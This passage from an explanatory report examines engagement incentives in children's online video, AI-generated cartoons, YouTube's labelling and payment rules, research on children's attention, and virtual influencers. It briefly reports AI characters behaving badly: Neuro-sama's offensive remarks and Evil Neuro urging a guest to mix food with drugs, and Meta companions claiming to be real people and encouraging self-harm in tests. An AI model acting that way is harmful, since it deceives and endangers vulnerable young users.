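If makers copy whatever attracts views, their videos will gradually take on the features of popular ones. The largest recent study of these features, *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem* (Wei, Yang and Chen, 2026), covers "kidfluencers", real children who appear in family videos, challenges and toy reviews. It sampled 5,051 videos from 79 YouTube channels and analysed the 4,208 from the 56 channels centred on a child. Language models, an image model and keyword rules rated each video's title, thumbnail and description for six features that earlier research had linked to the exploitation of children.

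The table's first results column compares videos on the same channel with and without each feature. The second gives the estimated effect of raising a feature's score from 0 to 1 while the other five features stay the same.

| Feature | Difference in views, same channel | Other features held equal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exaggerated emotion used as bait | +65.6% | +84% |
| Scripted or staged performance | +56.0% | +23% |
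| Exposure of private moments | +40.3% | +68% |
| Manufactured conflict | +39.7% | +42% |
| Challenges | +20.9% (not significant) | +1% (not significant) |
| Product placement | −3.8% (not significant) | +10% (not significant) |

The two columns use slightly different scales, but staged performance clearly looks less important in the second. Much of its apparent advantage may come from the emotional titles and thumbnails that often accompany it.

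People who checked 107 of the videos mostly agreed with the ratings of individual features. The overall exploitation score was less precise. It flagged 96 percent of the videos that these people considered risky, but about a third of all the videos it flagged were not risky in their judgment.

The study does not show that a shocked face causes more people to watch. A family might put its most dramatic thumbnails on the videos that took the most work, and those videos might have done well anyway. Wei and colleagues also could not separate viewers' preferences from YouTube's recommendations, or children's views from adults'. They excluded animated channels, so the results may not apply to AI-made nursery rhymes.

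Radesky's earlier study in *JAMA Network Open* examined what YouTube recommends to someone who searches as a child might. The researchers entered popular terms such as "memes", "Minecraft" and "Fortnite" and collected 2,880 thumbnails that appeared at the end of videos. More than half had shocking, dramatic or outrageous messages, according to Mostafavi in *Children often exposed to problematic clickbait during YouTube searches*. Just under a third showed violence, peril or pranks, and 29 percent had creepy or bizarre images.

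These thumbnails came from searches that suit older children better than toddlers. The study also covered only thumbnails that YouTube had recommended, so it cannot show whether calmer ones did worse. Still, a maker who copies what appears in these feeds will copy a lot of shock and drama, whether or not those qualities made the videos succeed.

### The letter to YouTube

On 1 April 2026, Fairplay sent the chief executives of Google and YouTube a letter with the signatures of 135 organizations and 102 experts. It argued that AI slop distorts children's sense of reality and hijacks their attention, and asked YouTube to:

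- label all AI-generated videos clearly;
- keep them out of YouTube Kids;
- ban them among videos "Made for Kids" on the main site;
- stop recommending them to anyone under 18;
- let parents switch them off, even when a child searches for them;
- stop investing in AI-made videos for children.

The last demand followed Google's announcement that it was investing $1 million in Animaj, a studio that makes AI videos for children.

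YouTube has gone furthest in labeling AI content. It already required makers to disclose realistic AI content, and in May 2026 it began adding labels itself when a maker had disclosed nothing and YouTube's software detected what the company called "significant photorealistic AI use", according to TechRound. It also made labels more prominent. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* explains that viewers previously had to open the description to find them unless the video dealt with a sensitive topic such as health or elections.

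The change does little for small children. Mashable's *AI content to be automatically labeled on YouTube* (2026) reports that the new labels did not apply to YouTube Kids and that YouTube's policy had so far excluded animation. Fairplay's *Statement on YouTube’s Pledge to Clearly Label AI Videos* objects that any labels on animated videos would stay buried in the description, and that such disclosures do not work for children. Most toddlers cannot read them, so a label could help only if a parent was also watching. YouTube told Gioino that it was developing labels for YouTube Kids but gave no date.

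YouTube did not agree to ban AI videos from the children's app, but said it limits them to "a small set of high-quality channels". The *Times* had found realistic AI videos there, though, and YouTube removed three after the newspaper sent them as examples. *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) reports that parents can block individual channels, but that in November 2026 YouTube still offered no way to block AI content as a category.

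### Payment rules and removals

YouTube's payment rules may affect this kind of loop more than labels do, because they determine whether views earn the maker anything. PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes* reports that in July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule the "inauthentic content" rule and confirmed that creators could still earn money from videos made with AI. By August 2026, YouTube also barred "generic" or "manipulative" content from earning money.

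Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said that three kinds of content cannot earn money on the platform: generic and repetitive videos, off-putting and emotionally manipulative videos, and AI personas (Dellinger, 2026, *YouTube Cracks Down on 'Off-Putting Content' and AI Slop*). He also said that AI can help people make more high-quality videos, which YouTube wants to encourage. YouTube therefore objects to certain results rather than to the use of AI, and someone has to judge which videos are "generic".

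YouTube also judges children's channels on quality. Its *Best practices for kids & family content* states that a channel with a strong focus on low-quality videos for children may lose its place in the partner programme, which gives creators a share of advertising revenue. High-quality children's videos get a boost in recommendations. In principle, a video would then need more than views to succeed, but this works only if YouTube can recognize quality among thousands of new uploads. YouTube has a simpler rule for music and excludes fully AI-made tracks from subscription payouts, according to Diab's *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026).

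YouTube's enforcement against children's channels has partly depended on outsiders flagging them. When the *Times* sent YouTube five channels as examples, YouTube suspended all five from the partner programme, which also blocked them from YouTube Kids. Franz called this a "Band-Aid approach", because YouTube seemed to act mainly on channels that journalists had found. She argued that the removals after Elsagate show that YouTube can act on a much larger scale.

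YouTube has also acted without such prompting. In January 2026 it removed 16 AI slop channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). These were not specifically children's channels.

"Faceless" creators, who make their videos themselves but never appear on camera, have complained about the crackdown. They say YouTube's algorithm now favours videos with a visible host and penalizes theirs as if they were AI-made. It is unclear how many have lost views or income for this reason. The problem could be worse for children's videos, since a hand-drawn nursery rhyme also has no host and is meant to be repetitive.

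YouTube is also testing a survey in which viewers rate AI slop on a five-point scale. Constantin reports concerns that Google might use the answers to train its own video generators. That would be a trained loop, with viewers' opinions rather than their watch time as the reward. There is no public evidence that Google does this, and the youngest viewers could not fill in the survey.

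## What does a child's attention measure, and what harm is shown?

A platform has to judge what its youngest viewers think of a video mainly from how long they watch it. How well watch time reflects their opinion depends on what held their attention.

### What draws a small child's eyes

Small children tend to look at whatever moves, flickers, makes a sudden noise or seems new. In the Brookings discussion, Radesky said this is useful. When she shows an infant a new object in her clinic, the infant looks straight at it, takes it in and then moves on. Preschoolers still have little control over their attention, so a video that produces one novelty after another can keep pulling it back. In one AI-made video that Radesky showed, an ice cream cone turns into a baby animal, its parents appear (one of them a pregnant vulture), and then something explodes and ice cream goes everywhere. A child could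 stare at this for some time even though it has no story to follow.

Comprehension matters too, though psychologists have disagreed about how much. Kostyrka-Allchorne, Cooper and Simpson set out the main positions in *Disentangling the effects of video pace and story realism on children’s attention*. Jerome Singer argued in 1980 that children watch passively. In his account, each cut or sudden movement triggers an orienting response, the reflex of turning towards a change, and a fast programme triggers it so often that the child never looks away. Daniel Anderson and Elizabeth Lorch replied in 1983 that children watch actively and keep looking when they can make sense of what is happening. In the same year, Aletha Huston and John Wright suggested a compromise, in which a cut can help a child understand that the story has moved to another place, but too many cuts make the story harder to follow.

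Watch time would be a fairly good measure of understanding if Anderson and Lorch were entirely right, but it would mostly measure how often the picture changed if Singer were. It probably reflects both, in proportions that vary with the child's age and the video. A generator could therefore raise watch time by making the story clearer or by adding attention-grabbing effects such as explosions.

### Does watching longer mean that a video is better?

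Suppose a four-year-old watches a cartoon about a dog for 60 seconds and one about a train for 30. Concluding from this that the dog cartoon is better for her requires several assumptions.

The app records how long a video played, which doesn't show that the child was watching. She may have left the room, or her brother may have been watching instead. This is a minor problem for a ten-second clip that she replays herself, and a bigger one for videos that start automatically.

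Another is that she watched because she liked it. That is probably true in most cases, especially if she asks for the dog again the next day. But surprise and mild fear can also hold a child's gaze, and she may have left the train cartoon only because dinner was ready.

It is harder to infer understanding from liking. Children tend to look away from things they cannot follow, which gives the inference some support, but the *Sesame Street* films about cooperation kept children interested and taught them nothing about it. Radesky called this kind of engagement "shallow", in contrast to following a storyline and having to think a little.

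Finally, she may understand the cartoon perfectly and gain only enjoyment. That has some value, but whether she is better off also depends on what she would have done instead. Watching for another thirty seconds might replace boredom, but if this happens often enough, it could replace an hour of sleep.

A rough calculation shows how weakly watch time can track benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that across many cartoons watch time correlates at 0.8 with looking, looking at 0.5 with understanding, and understanding at 0.5 with benefit. If nothing else connects them, the correlation between watch time and benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Cartoons two standard deviations above average in watch time would then be, on average, only 0.4 standard deviations above average in benefit. The real correlation could be higher or even negative, and nobody seems to have measured it for the videos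 in children's feeds.

Watch time is still useful to a maker, because children can't learn much from a cartoon they ignore. It is more useful for identifying cartoons children ignore than for choosing between two that hold their attention.

### What teenagers' reactions mean

Comprehension is less of a problem with teenagers, but their reactions are hard to interpret for other reasons. Teenagers are generally very sensitive to rewards and to friends' opinions, while their self-control keeps improving into early adulthood. A fifteen-year-old may plan to watch one video before bed but watch forty. Her watch time shows what she did, but not whether she wished the next morning that she had stopped.

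A like is also partly a social act. A child may like a video because her friends did, or to be seen liking it. She may spend a long time watching someone's holiday, clothes or face because she is comparing herself unfavourably with that person. This is in a way interest, and watch time would record it as such.

Not all teenagers respond alike, but a company that wanted to know what they thought of a video could ask them.

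### Fast cartoons and magical ones

The best-known experiment on children's programmes and self-control is *The Immediate Impact of Different Types of Television*, by Lillard and Peterson (2011). They randomly assigned sixty four-year-olds to draw or to watch nine minutes of either a fast cartoon, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, or a slower educational one, *Caillou*. The scene changed completely every 11 seconds on average in *SpongeBob* and every 34 seconds in *Caillou*.

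The children then did four tasks that require executive function, the skills people use to control their attention and behaviour. They moved disks between pegs according to rules, touched their toes when told to touch their heads, repeated numbers backwards, and tried to wait up to five and a half minutes for a larger snack.

| Task | Fast cartoon | Educational cartoon | Drawing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
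| Children who solved the disk puzzle | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Average score for touching the opposite part | 19.7 | 33.2 | 30.6 |
| Average score for numbers backwards | 3.85 | 4.21 | 3.90 |
| Average wait for the larger snack | 146 seconds | 257 seconds | 242 seconds |

The activity the children had just done accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in their combined score on the first three tasks, after allowing for age, and 12 percent of the variation in how long they waited. Those are large effects for nine minutes of television, but the estimates are imprecise. Based on the published averages, children waited 111 seconds longer after the educational cartoon than after the fast one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 20 to 200 seconds.

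The results are less clear-cut than the usual summary, that fast cartoons harm self-control and educational ones don't. The groups barely differed at repeating numbers backwards. On the disk puzzle, the *Caillou* group did only slightly better than the *SpongeBob* group and much worse than the drawing group. The difference between the two cartoon groups' combined scores was of borderline statistical significance.

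The two cartoons also differed in much more than speed. *SpongeBob* is full of impossible events and suits older children, whereas *Caillou* is about an ordinary small boy. Lillard, Drell and colleagues (2015) tested which difference mattered in *Further Examination of the Immediate Impact of Television on Children’s Executive Function*. In a study of 80 four-year-olds, fantastical shows lowered executive function whether they were fast or slow. In another study, of 60 children, a fast and fantastical educational show had as much effect as a fast and fantastical entertainment show.

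Kostyrka-Allchorne and colleagues later found the opposite. They filmed a man reading two picture books, one about children visiting a library and one about a witch and her talking animals. They edited each film into a fast version, with about 17 to 19 picture changes a minute, and a slow version, with about 7. Among 187 children aged three and a half to five, those who heard the witch story were better afterwards at holding back an automatic response. The speed of the film made no difference to this, though children reacted faster after the fast version of the library story.

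Hearing a man describe a flying broomstick may not be much like seeing one fly. The study also used only one book of each kind, so the witch story could have helped for a reason unrelated to magic.

Essex, Bedford and colleagues (2025), in *Toddlers Viewing Fantastical Cartoons*, controlled visual features more closely. They had noticed that the shows with bad effects in Lillard's experiments also had more flicker and more edges, which both draw the eyes automatically. So they paired clips from the same *Looney Tunes* episodes, one with an impossible event, such as Daffy Duck multiplying to perform a dance routine, and one without. The clips in each pair had the same characters and similar amounts of flicker. Thirty-six toddlers aged 18 months watched the clips with impossible events on one visit and the clips without them on another.

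Between clips, the toddlers saw a distracting shape on one side of the screen and then a reward on the other. Over repeated trials, toddlers usually learn to ignore the distraction and look ahead to where the reward will appear. These toddlers did so less after the magical clips. The magical clips didn't shorten their glances or make them turn to the distraction faster, though Singer's account might suggest they would. Essex and colleagues think the toddlers may have found the impossible events tiring to make sense of.

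The combined experiments give a clearer answer about fast pacing than about fantastical content. *Fantastical content, not editing speed, depletes children's cognitive resources* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis by Ashley Hinten, Damian Scarf and Kana Imuta. Fast programmes had no significant overall effect on attention and executive function (19 studies, 1,431 children), but fantastical programmes had a negative effect (16 studies, 1,297 children). Hinten told Dolan that the difference "was not especially large" and probably didn't last long. In some of the studies, fantasy improved performance.

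Small samples are one likely reason for the disagreement. With 20 children in each group, as in Lillard and Peterson's experiment, an effect must be about 0.9 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, which is very large for a few minutes of television. Smaller effects will usually go undetected, and those that reach significance will tend to look larger than they are. *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention* (Namazi and Sadeghi, 2024) reviewed 15 experiments and found that only seven had tested the children before they watched anything. Age may also matter. In one of the 15 experiments, a fast video lowered four-year-olds' scores for directing their attention but raised six-year-olds' scores.

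These findings give some reason to worry about AI-made cartoons that show impossible events, such as horses hatching from eggs, but just as much reason to worry about fairy tales. Hardly anyone would give up fairy tales to improve a child's score on a disk puzzle ten minutes later.

### Learning from a screen

Toddlers generally learn less from a demonstration on video than from the same demonstration in person, which psychologists call the video deficit. For example, a toddler is more likely to copy a woman who shows him how to take a mitten off a puppet if she is in the room than if she is on a screen. One possible reason is that a person on a screen does not respond to the child. The child may also have trouble connecting a flat picture with the real puppet.

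The gap narrows as children get older. *A Review of Evidence on the Role of Digital Technology* reports that by about three they can follow and learn from programmes that suit their age. The review also describes a study in which children who had watched entertainment television before three had more attention problems later, while those who had watched educational television did not. Parents who choose educational programmes may differ in other ways, so the programmes may not explain the result.

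A screen that responds could reduce the video deficit. Ying Xu, an education researcher at Harvard, has tested this with AI characters. In a 2022 trial published in the journal *Child Development*, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from a person or a smart speaker, with or without questions along the way. The questions improved the children's understanding about as much when the speaker asked them as when the person did. In another study, the main character of the science cartoon *Elinor Wonders Why* asked children questions during an episode and responded to their answers. These children did better on a science test about the episode than those who watched the ordinary broadcast.

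The researchers tested the children immediately after the story or episode, so the trials don't show how much the children remembered a month later. The researchers also planned the questions around what they wanted children to learn, rather than letting a generator find out what keeps children watching. Still, the trials are good evidence that using AI in children's media need not make it worse.

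### Heavy viewing

Most research on harm concerns how much time children spend with screens, regardless of who made the videos. It covers many thousands of children, but most of it is observational.

The reviews disagree about small children. A 2026 review of research on two- to five-year-olds, *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children*, reports that those with more screen exposure commonly had weaker attention and executive function. But *Exposure to interactive media, but at low levels*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 7,740 children under six, found no significant overall relation between media exposure and executive function. It did find that low levels of interactive media were associated with better executive function.

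*Digital media exposure and pediatric health*, a set of recommendations from Italian paediatricians, cites a Canadian study of 18-month-olds. Each extra half hour a day on a mobile device was associated with more than double the odds that parents would report a delay in their child's speech. If 5 percent of children with no device time had a delay, doubling the odds would mean a delay in about 9.5 percent of those with half an hour a day. Screens may have replaced conversation with parents, but parents may also hand a phone more often to a child who is frustrated because he can't yet say what he wants.

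Family circumstances could explain some of these associations, though perhaps not all. *Viewing Fantastical Events in Animated Television Shows* describes a study that compared several signs of a chaotic home, including noise, crowding and a lack of routine. Only habitually having the television on predicted preschoolers' attention problems.

Teenagers who use digital technology more have slightly lower wellbeing on average. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States, and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06. Even if technology caused the whole difference, a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have wellbeing about 0.06 standard deviations below average.

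An effect can be small on average but larger for a few people. If heavy use lowered the wellbeing of one teenager in 20 by half a standard deviation and did nothing to the rest, the average drop would be 0.025 standard deviations. The surveys are compatible with this, but they are equally compatible with a tiny effect on everyone or with unhappy teenagers turning to their phones, so they don't show that a vulnerable minority exists.

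Associations are stronger for short videos. A 2025 meta-analysis by Nguyen and colleagues in *Psychological Bulletin* combined 71 studies of short-video use, with about 98,000 participants of various ages, and found an average correlation of −0.38 with attention. This is much larger than the −0.06 for wellbeing, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they concern different outcomes. Some of the studies also measured compulsive use, and a person who reports being unable to stop watching has already reported a problem with self-control. Only experiments or careful long-term studies could show how much of the association comes from the videos.

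### Violent fruit and AI-made videos

On 17 August 2026, Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026) reported a "new study" of AI-made videos. The study was an essay in *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* by Pugnana (2026) and two colleagues at ITSTIME, an Italian centre that studies terrorism. They monitored TikTok and found cartoons in which cute fruit and vegetables torture and kill one another. In one, a carrot kills a potato with a saw. In another, a "Carrot Khalifah" promises his army that "the Carrot State will rise again", a parody of an Islamic State slogan. Under some of the videos, users posted extremist symbols and slang.

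The essay is reasonable evidence that such videos exist and that TikTok's moderation has missed some of them. It can't show that the videos damage children's thinking or make children violent. The researchers tested no children and had no comparison group, and the essay doesn't say how many children saw the videos. It uses "brain rot" as a popular term for the effects of watching a lot of fast, meaningless media, and the researchers did not measure cognitive decline. The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’* points out that they mostly wrote that the videos "may" have these effects. The headline's "could cause" kept some of that caution, but calling the essay a study suggested a kind of evidence it did not contain.

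In a larger study, *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, a paper for a 2026 conference on social media, Xue, Nishimine and colleagues analysed 4,492 short videos that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube had recommended to test accounts posing as 8- and 16-year-olds. Some of the imaginary 16-year-olds had mental health difficulties. People rated whether each video was intended for children, unsuitable for children under 13, or likely to cause distress. Of the 719 videos intended for children, 259, or 36 percent, counted as unsafe.

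That figure needs care because a video counted as unsafe if even one rater flagged it. If five people rated a harmless video and each had a 5 percent chance of flagging it by mistake, about 23 percent of harmless videos would count as unsafe. The same rule determined which videos counted as intended for children. The definition of distress was also broad, covering frightening films and true crime as well as make-up influencers and luxurious parties, which might make a teenager feel inadequate.

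More surprisingly, distressing videos in the study had fewer views and likes than others, and unsuitable videos did not clearly differ from the rest. If the same were true of children's watch time, a generator trained on it might learn to avoid distressing videos. But the views and likes came from all users, not just children, and a video can waste a child's time without being distressing. Xue and colleagues also collected the videos in spring 2023, before AI-made clips had become common, and did not separate AI-made videos from others.

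Neither Pugnana's essay nor Xue and colleagues' study measured effects on children. Nobody seems to have compared children who watched AI-made cartoons with children who watched similar cartoons by human animators. So there is no direct evidence that AI-made videos harm children because AI made them. Particular videos could still be harmful, as a frightening or false one would be no matter who made it.

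### Training on engagement

There is also no direct evidence from children about the effects of training a generator on engagement. The closest experiments used simulated adults, and the television experiments compared programmes that people had made for ordinary reasons.

A trial could separate the possible causes of harm. Researchers would train two copies of the same video generator, one to increase children's watch time and the other to improve their understanding. With parents' consent, they would randomly assign children to watch cartoons from one of the two copies or from a human studio. Every child would watch for the same number of minutes a day. After several weeks, the researchers would test what the children had understood and how well they could control their attention, and ask parents about their children's sleep.

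If children shown the watch-time cartoons did worse than those shown cartoons from the other copy, the training target would be the cause. If children in both AI groups did worse than those shown the studio's cartoons, the problem would more likely be the generator. Another group could watch the watch-time cartoons for as long as they liked, to show how much harm came from the extra viewing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, the researchers would need about 400 children in each, twenty times as many per group as Lillard and Peterson had.

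## How do virtual influencers use audience feedback?

A virtual influencer is a fictional, computer-generated persona with a social media following. As a recurring character, it can give a child a reason to come back the next day, while a single cartoon only has to hold her attention until it ends. Its makers can change its face, voice, personality or story based on how followers react.

Studios script some virtual influencers, such as Lil Miquela on Instagram. Human performers play others, such as Bloo on YouTube, with help from AI. Neuro-sama, on the streaming site Twitch, runs on a language model that answers viewers live. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained such a character on young viewers' engagement. In the best-documented cases, people read audience reactions and decide what to change.

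### Scripted characters

The start-up Brud launched the virtual influencer Lil Miquela in 2016. She now has 2.5 million Instagram followers, according to Pursuit's *The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist* (2026), and has appeared in campaigns for Calvin Klein and Prada. People designed her pictures and wrote her opinions, so any response to her followers had to come from those people. Little is public about which numbers they watched or what they changed as a result.

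*Your Favorite Creator Isn't Real* (Moore, 2026) describes a smaller character in much more detail. Moore works for the venture capital firm a16z. In August 2026 she posted 20 TikTok videos of Janie, an invented 19-year-old trying to join a sorority at the University of Alabama. Making them took about thirty minutes a day and $100 in credits for AI tools.

Moore changed several things in response to comments. When a viewer marvelled at how clear one video was, she lowered the resolution of the next to make it look more like it was filmed on a teenager's phone. When Janie seemed to have been rejected by every sorority, viewers objected that the story couldn't end there, and Moore wrote her a second chance. Once most commenters had decided that Janie was AI, Moore added jokes for them, such as a promise that Janie tries "not to hallucinate".

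A human runs this loop, and each cycle takes about a day. The first video had almost 100,000 views but only a little over 100 comments, so the feedback came from a small part of the audience. Moore describes the people who follow sorority recruitment as mostly adult women, so Janie's case shows how quickly a maker can adjust a persona but not how children would respond.

### Bloo's performers

Jordi van den Bussche, a Dutch YouTuber known as Kwebbelkop, created the blue-haired character Bloo after years of making daily gaming videos exhausted him. Bloo plays *Grand Theft Auto* and *Minecraft*. By October 2025, the character had 2.7 million subscribers and more than 700 million views, according to Fortune (2025), and van den Bussche said it had earned millions of dollars. *Minecraft* is popular with children, but van den Bussche has not published the ages of Bloo's viewers.

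Tubefilter's *VTubers are the future of YouTube. Just ask Kwebbelkop and Bloo* (2022) explains that motion capture software transfers a performer's movements to Bloo's animated body, and that voice cloning can make different performers sound the same. Three people had played Bloo by then. Van den Bussche said that he could always mould such a character's personality to suit its audience, and he planned to use data from his channels to improve his characters.

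He gave no example of a trait he had changed because of the data. The interview also helped promote his business, so it is better evidence of his intentions than of how much the data shaped Bloo. Changing a joke or a game might take a day, while a new body or voice would probably take longer.

Bloo also shows that it can be unclear what counts as an AI character. Van den Bussche said many people thought Bloo was an AI that ran its own channel, and that there were "elements of truth" in this. YouTube recently refused to pay for AI personas, but this might not affect Bloo because a person performs the character.

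### Neuro-sama's live audience

Neuro-sama combines a language model with an animated girl and a synthetic voice. Its creator, a British programmer who calls himself Vedal, relaunched it in December 2022 as a character that could talk to viewers. In January 2026 his channel became the third most-subscribed in Twitch's history, with a peak of 343,215 subscribers.

Viewers influence Neuro-sama at two speeds. Their chat messages become part of the language model's input, so a message can change the character's next remark within seconds, without anyone having to approve the remark or change the model's parameters. Vedal makes the slower changes. He cut the streams from nine hours to two or three, partly so that they wouldn't become boring, and on "developer streams" he works on the code while viewers suggest changes.

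Fast feedback can go wrong before a person can step in. Twitch banned the channel for two weeks in January 2023, and many people attributed the ban to offensive remarks that included Holocaust denial. Vedal thought the remarks came from attempts at witty replies to the chat. He strengthened the filter and began selecting the training data by hand.

Viewers also shaped ai_sponge, a stream that used a character children already knew. In March 2023 it began generating endless conversations between SpongeBob and his friends, partly from suggestions in an unrestricted chat. Viewers steered the dialogue towards sex, with no editor to reject their suggestions, and platforms repeatedly banned the stream.

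It is unclear whether viewers' reactions also train Neuro-sama. *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot* (Hu and Freeman, 2026) quotes a viewer who believes that both Vedal and the chat have trained the character to be mean. Vedal has declined to explain how Neuro-sama's speech model works, so the viewer could be right or could just be describing how the model responds to hostile messages.

The chat could also help train other models. Twitch's owner, Amazon, may use a channel's streams, clips and chat to train generative AI unless the user opts out, according to *Twitch Adds Setting Letting Users Opt Out of AI Training* (Gil, 2026). This training would not necessarily tune a model on engagement, because a model can learn how people talk from chat messages without being rewarded for making them talk more.

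### One-sided friendships

A boy who watches Bloo every day for a year may know the character's jokes and habits as well as a friend's, though Bloo's performers don't know he exists. Psychologists call this kind of one-sided bond with a media figure a parasocial relationship. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe how television viewers came to feel they knew presenters personally.

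These bonds are common and can be useful. In *Toddlers' Learning From Socially Meaningful Video Characters*, Lauricella, Gola and Calvert (2011) found that toddlers learned to nest cups from a video of Elmo, whom they knew from *Sesame Street*, but not from a similar video with an unfamiliar character. A trusted character might help a child learn, but the same trust could make an advertisement more persuasive or make it harder for the child to stop watching.

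Researchers disagree about whether viewers' relationship with Neuro-sama is parasocial, because the character can reply. A viewer may get a personal answer but competes for it with thousands of others. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the character's fans through 334 questionnaires and 12 interviews. It found that unpredictable exchanges attracted fans, shared emotional events strengthened their loyalty, and a consistent personality sustained their attachment.

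Hu and Freeman analysed 1,891 comments on clips that a fan channel posted between January 2023 and April 2025. About 29 percent concerned the character's personality, its growth or its relationship with its AI "twin", Evil Neuro. Some viewers compared software updates to a person growing up, or found a delay caused by too many donations "cute".

Another 9 percent raised concerns about emotional harm. Some viewers felt sad after a gloomy conversation, while the character moved on at once. Others believed a guest was struggling with her mental health and were uncomfortable when Evil Neuro urged her to mix chicken with drugs. A human streamer might have noticed the guest's distress or felt responsible afterwards.

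The percentages don't show how many viewers were upset. The researchers used only comments longer than ten words from a channel for committed fans, and deliberately took a larger share of comments from less popular videos. They also removed personal details and did not report ages, so they couldn't compare teenagers with adults.

### Why a character is easier to tune than a person

A human influencer can also read comments and change what she does. She might cut her hair, but she can't get younger, work all night or play a different personality every week for a year. She may refuse to cry on camera, even if crying brings in followers. Whoever decides whether a computer-made character cries doesn't have to live with the character's public image.

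Van den Bussche made a similar case for Bloo, arguing that such characters never tire or need to retire and that they let creators correct past mistakes (Tubefilter, *The gaming star who’s turning himself into a VTuber*, 2023). He also said that "you can run 100 channels". A studio could keep the most popular character and drop the rest, much as a ranker picks the best video from a pool.

The studio would have to wait for each character to find an audience, and would then have less freedom to change that character. Ye and colleagues' findings suggest that fans who value a consistent personality would dislike frequent redesigns. Van den Bussche's solution was to keep very few of Bloo's traits fixed. Bloo is vegan but can be any gender or age, and Van den Bussche compared changing its voice to changing the actor who plays Spider-Man.

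Makers can therefore keep a character's core traits stable and tune the rest. A child's favourite character could keep its name and blue hair while its stories became sadder, its episodes ended more often on a cliffhanger, or its jokes mentioned a sponsor. Each change might be too small for the child to notice. Cartoon characters have always been ageless and easy to redraw, but generative tools let a maker try such changes in an afternoon.

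### Do viewers know, and do they mind?

Janie's viewers quickly realized that she was AI-generated. About 30 percent of the comments on her first video said so, and by the second day people on Reddit had noticed that her dresser had three drawers in one video and four in another. Viewers kept watching anyway, and commented on Moore's technique as well as the plot. Many popular characters aren't designed to look real. Moore mentions "Italian brainrot", a set of AI-made characters, including a shark in shoes and a ballerina with a coffee cup for a head, that drew billions of views and led parents to buy toys.

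It is harder to tell whether a stream is AI-generated when its maker gives contradictory answers. *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the 22-year-old streamer N3on announced that an AI version of himself would stream whenever he was offline, then told viewers during a stream that it was "not AI".

Moore did not label Janie's videos as AI-generated, although TikTok requires it, because she wanted to see how many the platform would detect. TikTok labelled eight of the 20. She saw no effect of the labels on views or comments, but this was a weak test because TikTok did not choose the eight at random and many viewers already knew that Janie was AI-generated. The sample was also small. With eight labelled videos and 12 unlabelled ones, she had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect on views only if it was at least about 1.3 standard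 deviations.

*Unreal influence* (Sands, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) compared adults' reactions to AI and human influencers in two controlled experiments. Participants trusted the AI influencer less, but they were just as willing to follow it and more likely to talk about it. Knowing that a character is artificial may therefore reduce trust without reducing the engagement that its maker measures.

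The closest experiments with younger people concern advertising by human influencers. De Jans, Cauberghe and Hudders (2018), in *How an Advertising Disclosure Alerts Young Adolescents to Sponsored Vlogs*, tested adolescents aged 11 to 14. A disclosure helped them recognize the advertising and made them more critical of it, which lowered their trust in the vlogger and their interest in buying the product. This is encouraging, but the disclosure was about payment, and a notice that the vlogger isn't a real person could have a different effect.

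Labels seem to help less with body image. *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers, 2020) combined earlier experiments and found that labels on idealized pictures gave no overall protection. Most of this research involves young women looking at retouched photographs. A teenager who sees a label on a virtual influencer might compare herself less with a body that no one has, or she might still want to look like it. The photograph experiments give some reason to expect the second, but they can't settle the question for virtual influencers.

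### AI characters offered to teenagers

Meta offered teenagers AI characters to talk to privately. Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that rates media for families, tested Meta's AI companions and recommended that nobody under 18 use them. In its tests, companions claimed to be real people and encouraged dangerous behaviour, including self-harm. Such tests can find serious failures but don't show how often teenagers run into them.

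The potential audience is large. Meta planned to let parents turn off one-on-one chats with its characters, but not its general AI assistant (Ortutay, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*, 2025). It also promised parents a better view of how teenagers use AI (Meta, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, 2025).

Meta then paused teenagers' access to the characters worldwide. It announced the pause on 23 January 2026 (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). The pause also covers people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's software identifies as minors (The Decoder, *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*). Meta is planning a version for teenagers that keeps to topics such as school, sport and hobbies.

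*Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool, added in October 2026, that shows parents the topics their children raise with Meta's AI app but not the conversations. This protects some of a teenager's privacy, but a parent could learn that her son had asked about football without learning that the assistant had flattered him for an hour.

Later that month Meta released Waddle World, in which users hatch and look after a pixelated pet. Meta offers the app to adults in the Philippines, according to *Meta lance un drôle de Tamagotchi dopé à l'IA qui vous écoute* (Loupia, 2026), although *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents it as a children's app. The cute pet may well attract children, but the app is not evidence that Meta has launched an AI companion for them.

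The user tells the pet about her day, and the app turns this into an illustrated diary page. The pet remembers what she says, and the app can create content around her interests. According to its App Store listing, the app collects her location, contact information and user ID. Meta promises "no streaks to protect, no scores to chase", which rules out two common ways of getting people to return every day. A pet that remembers yesterday's argument with a friend might bring her back anyway. The app could personalize the diary through its prompts alone, and Meta has not said that it also trains the app on return visits.

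### What makers have to disclose

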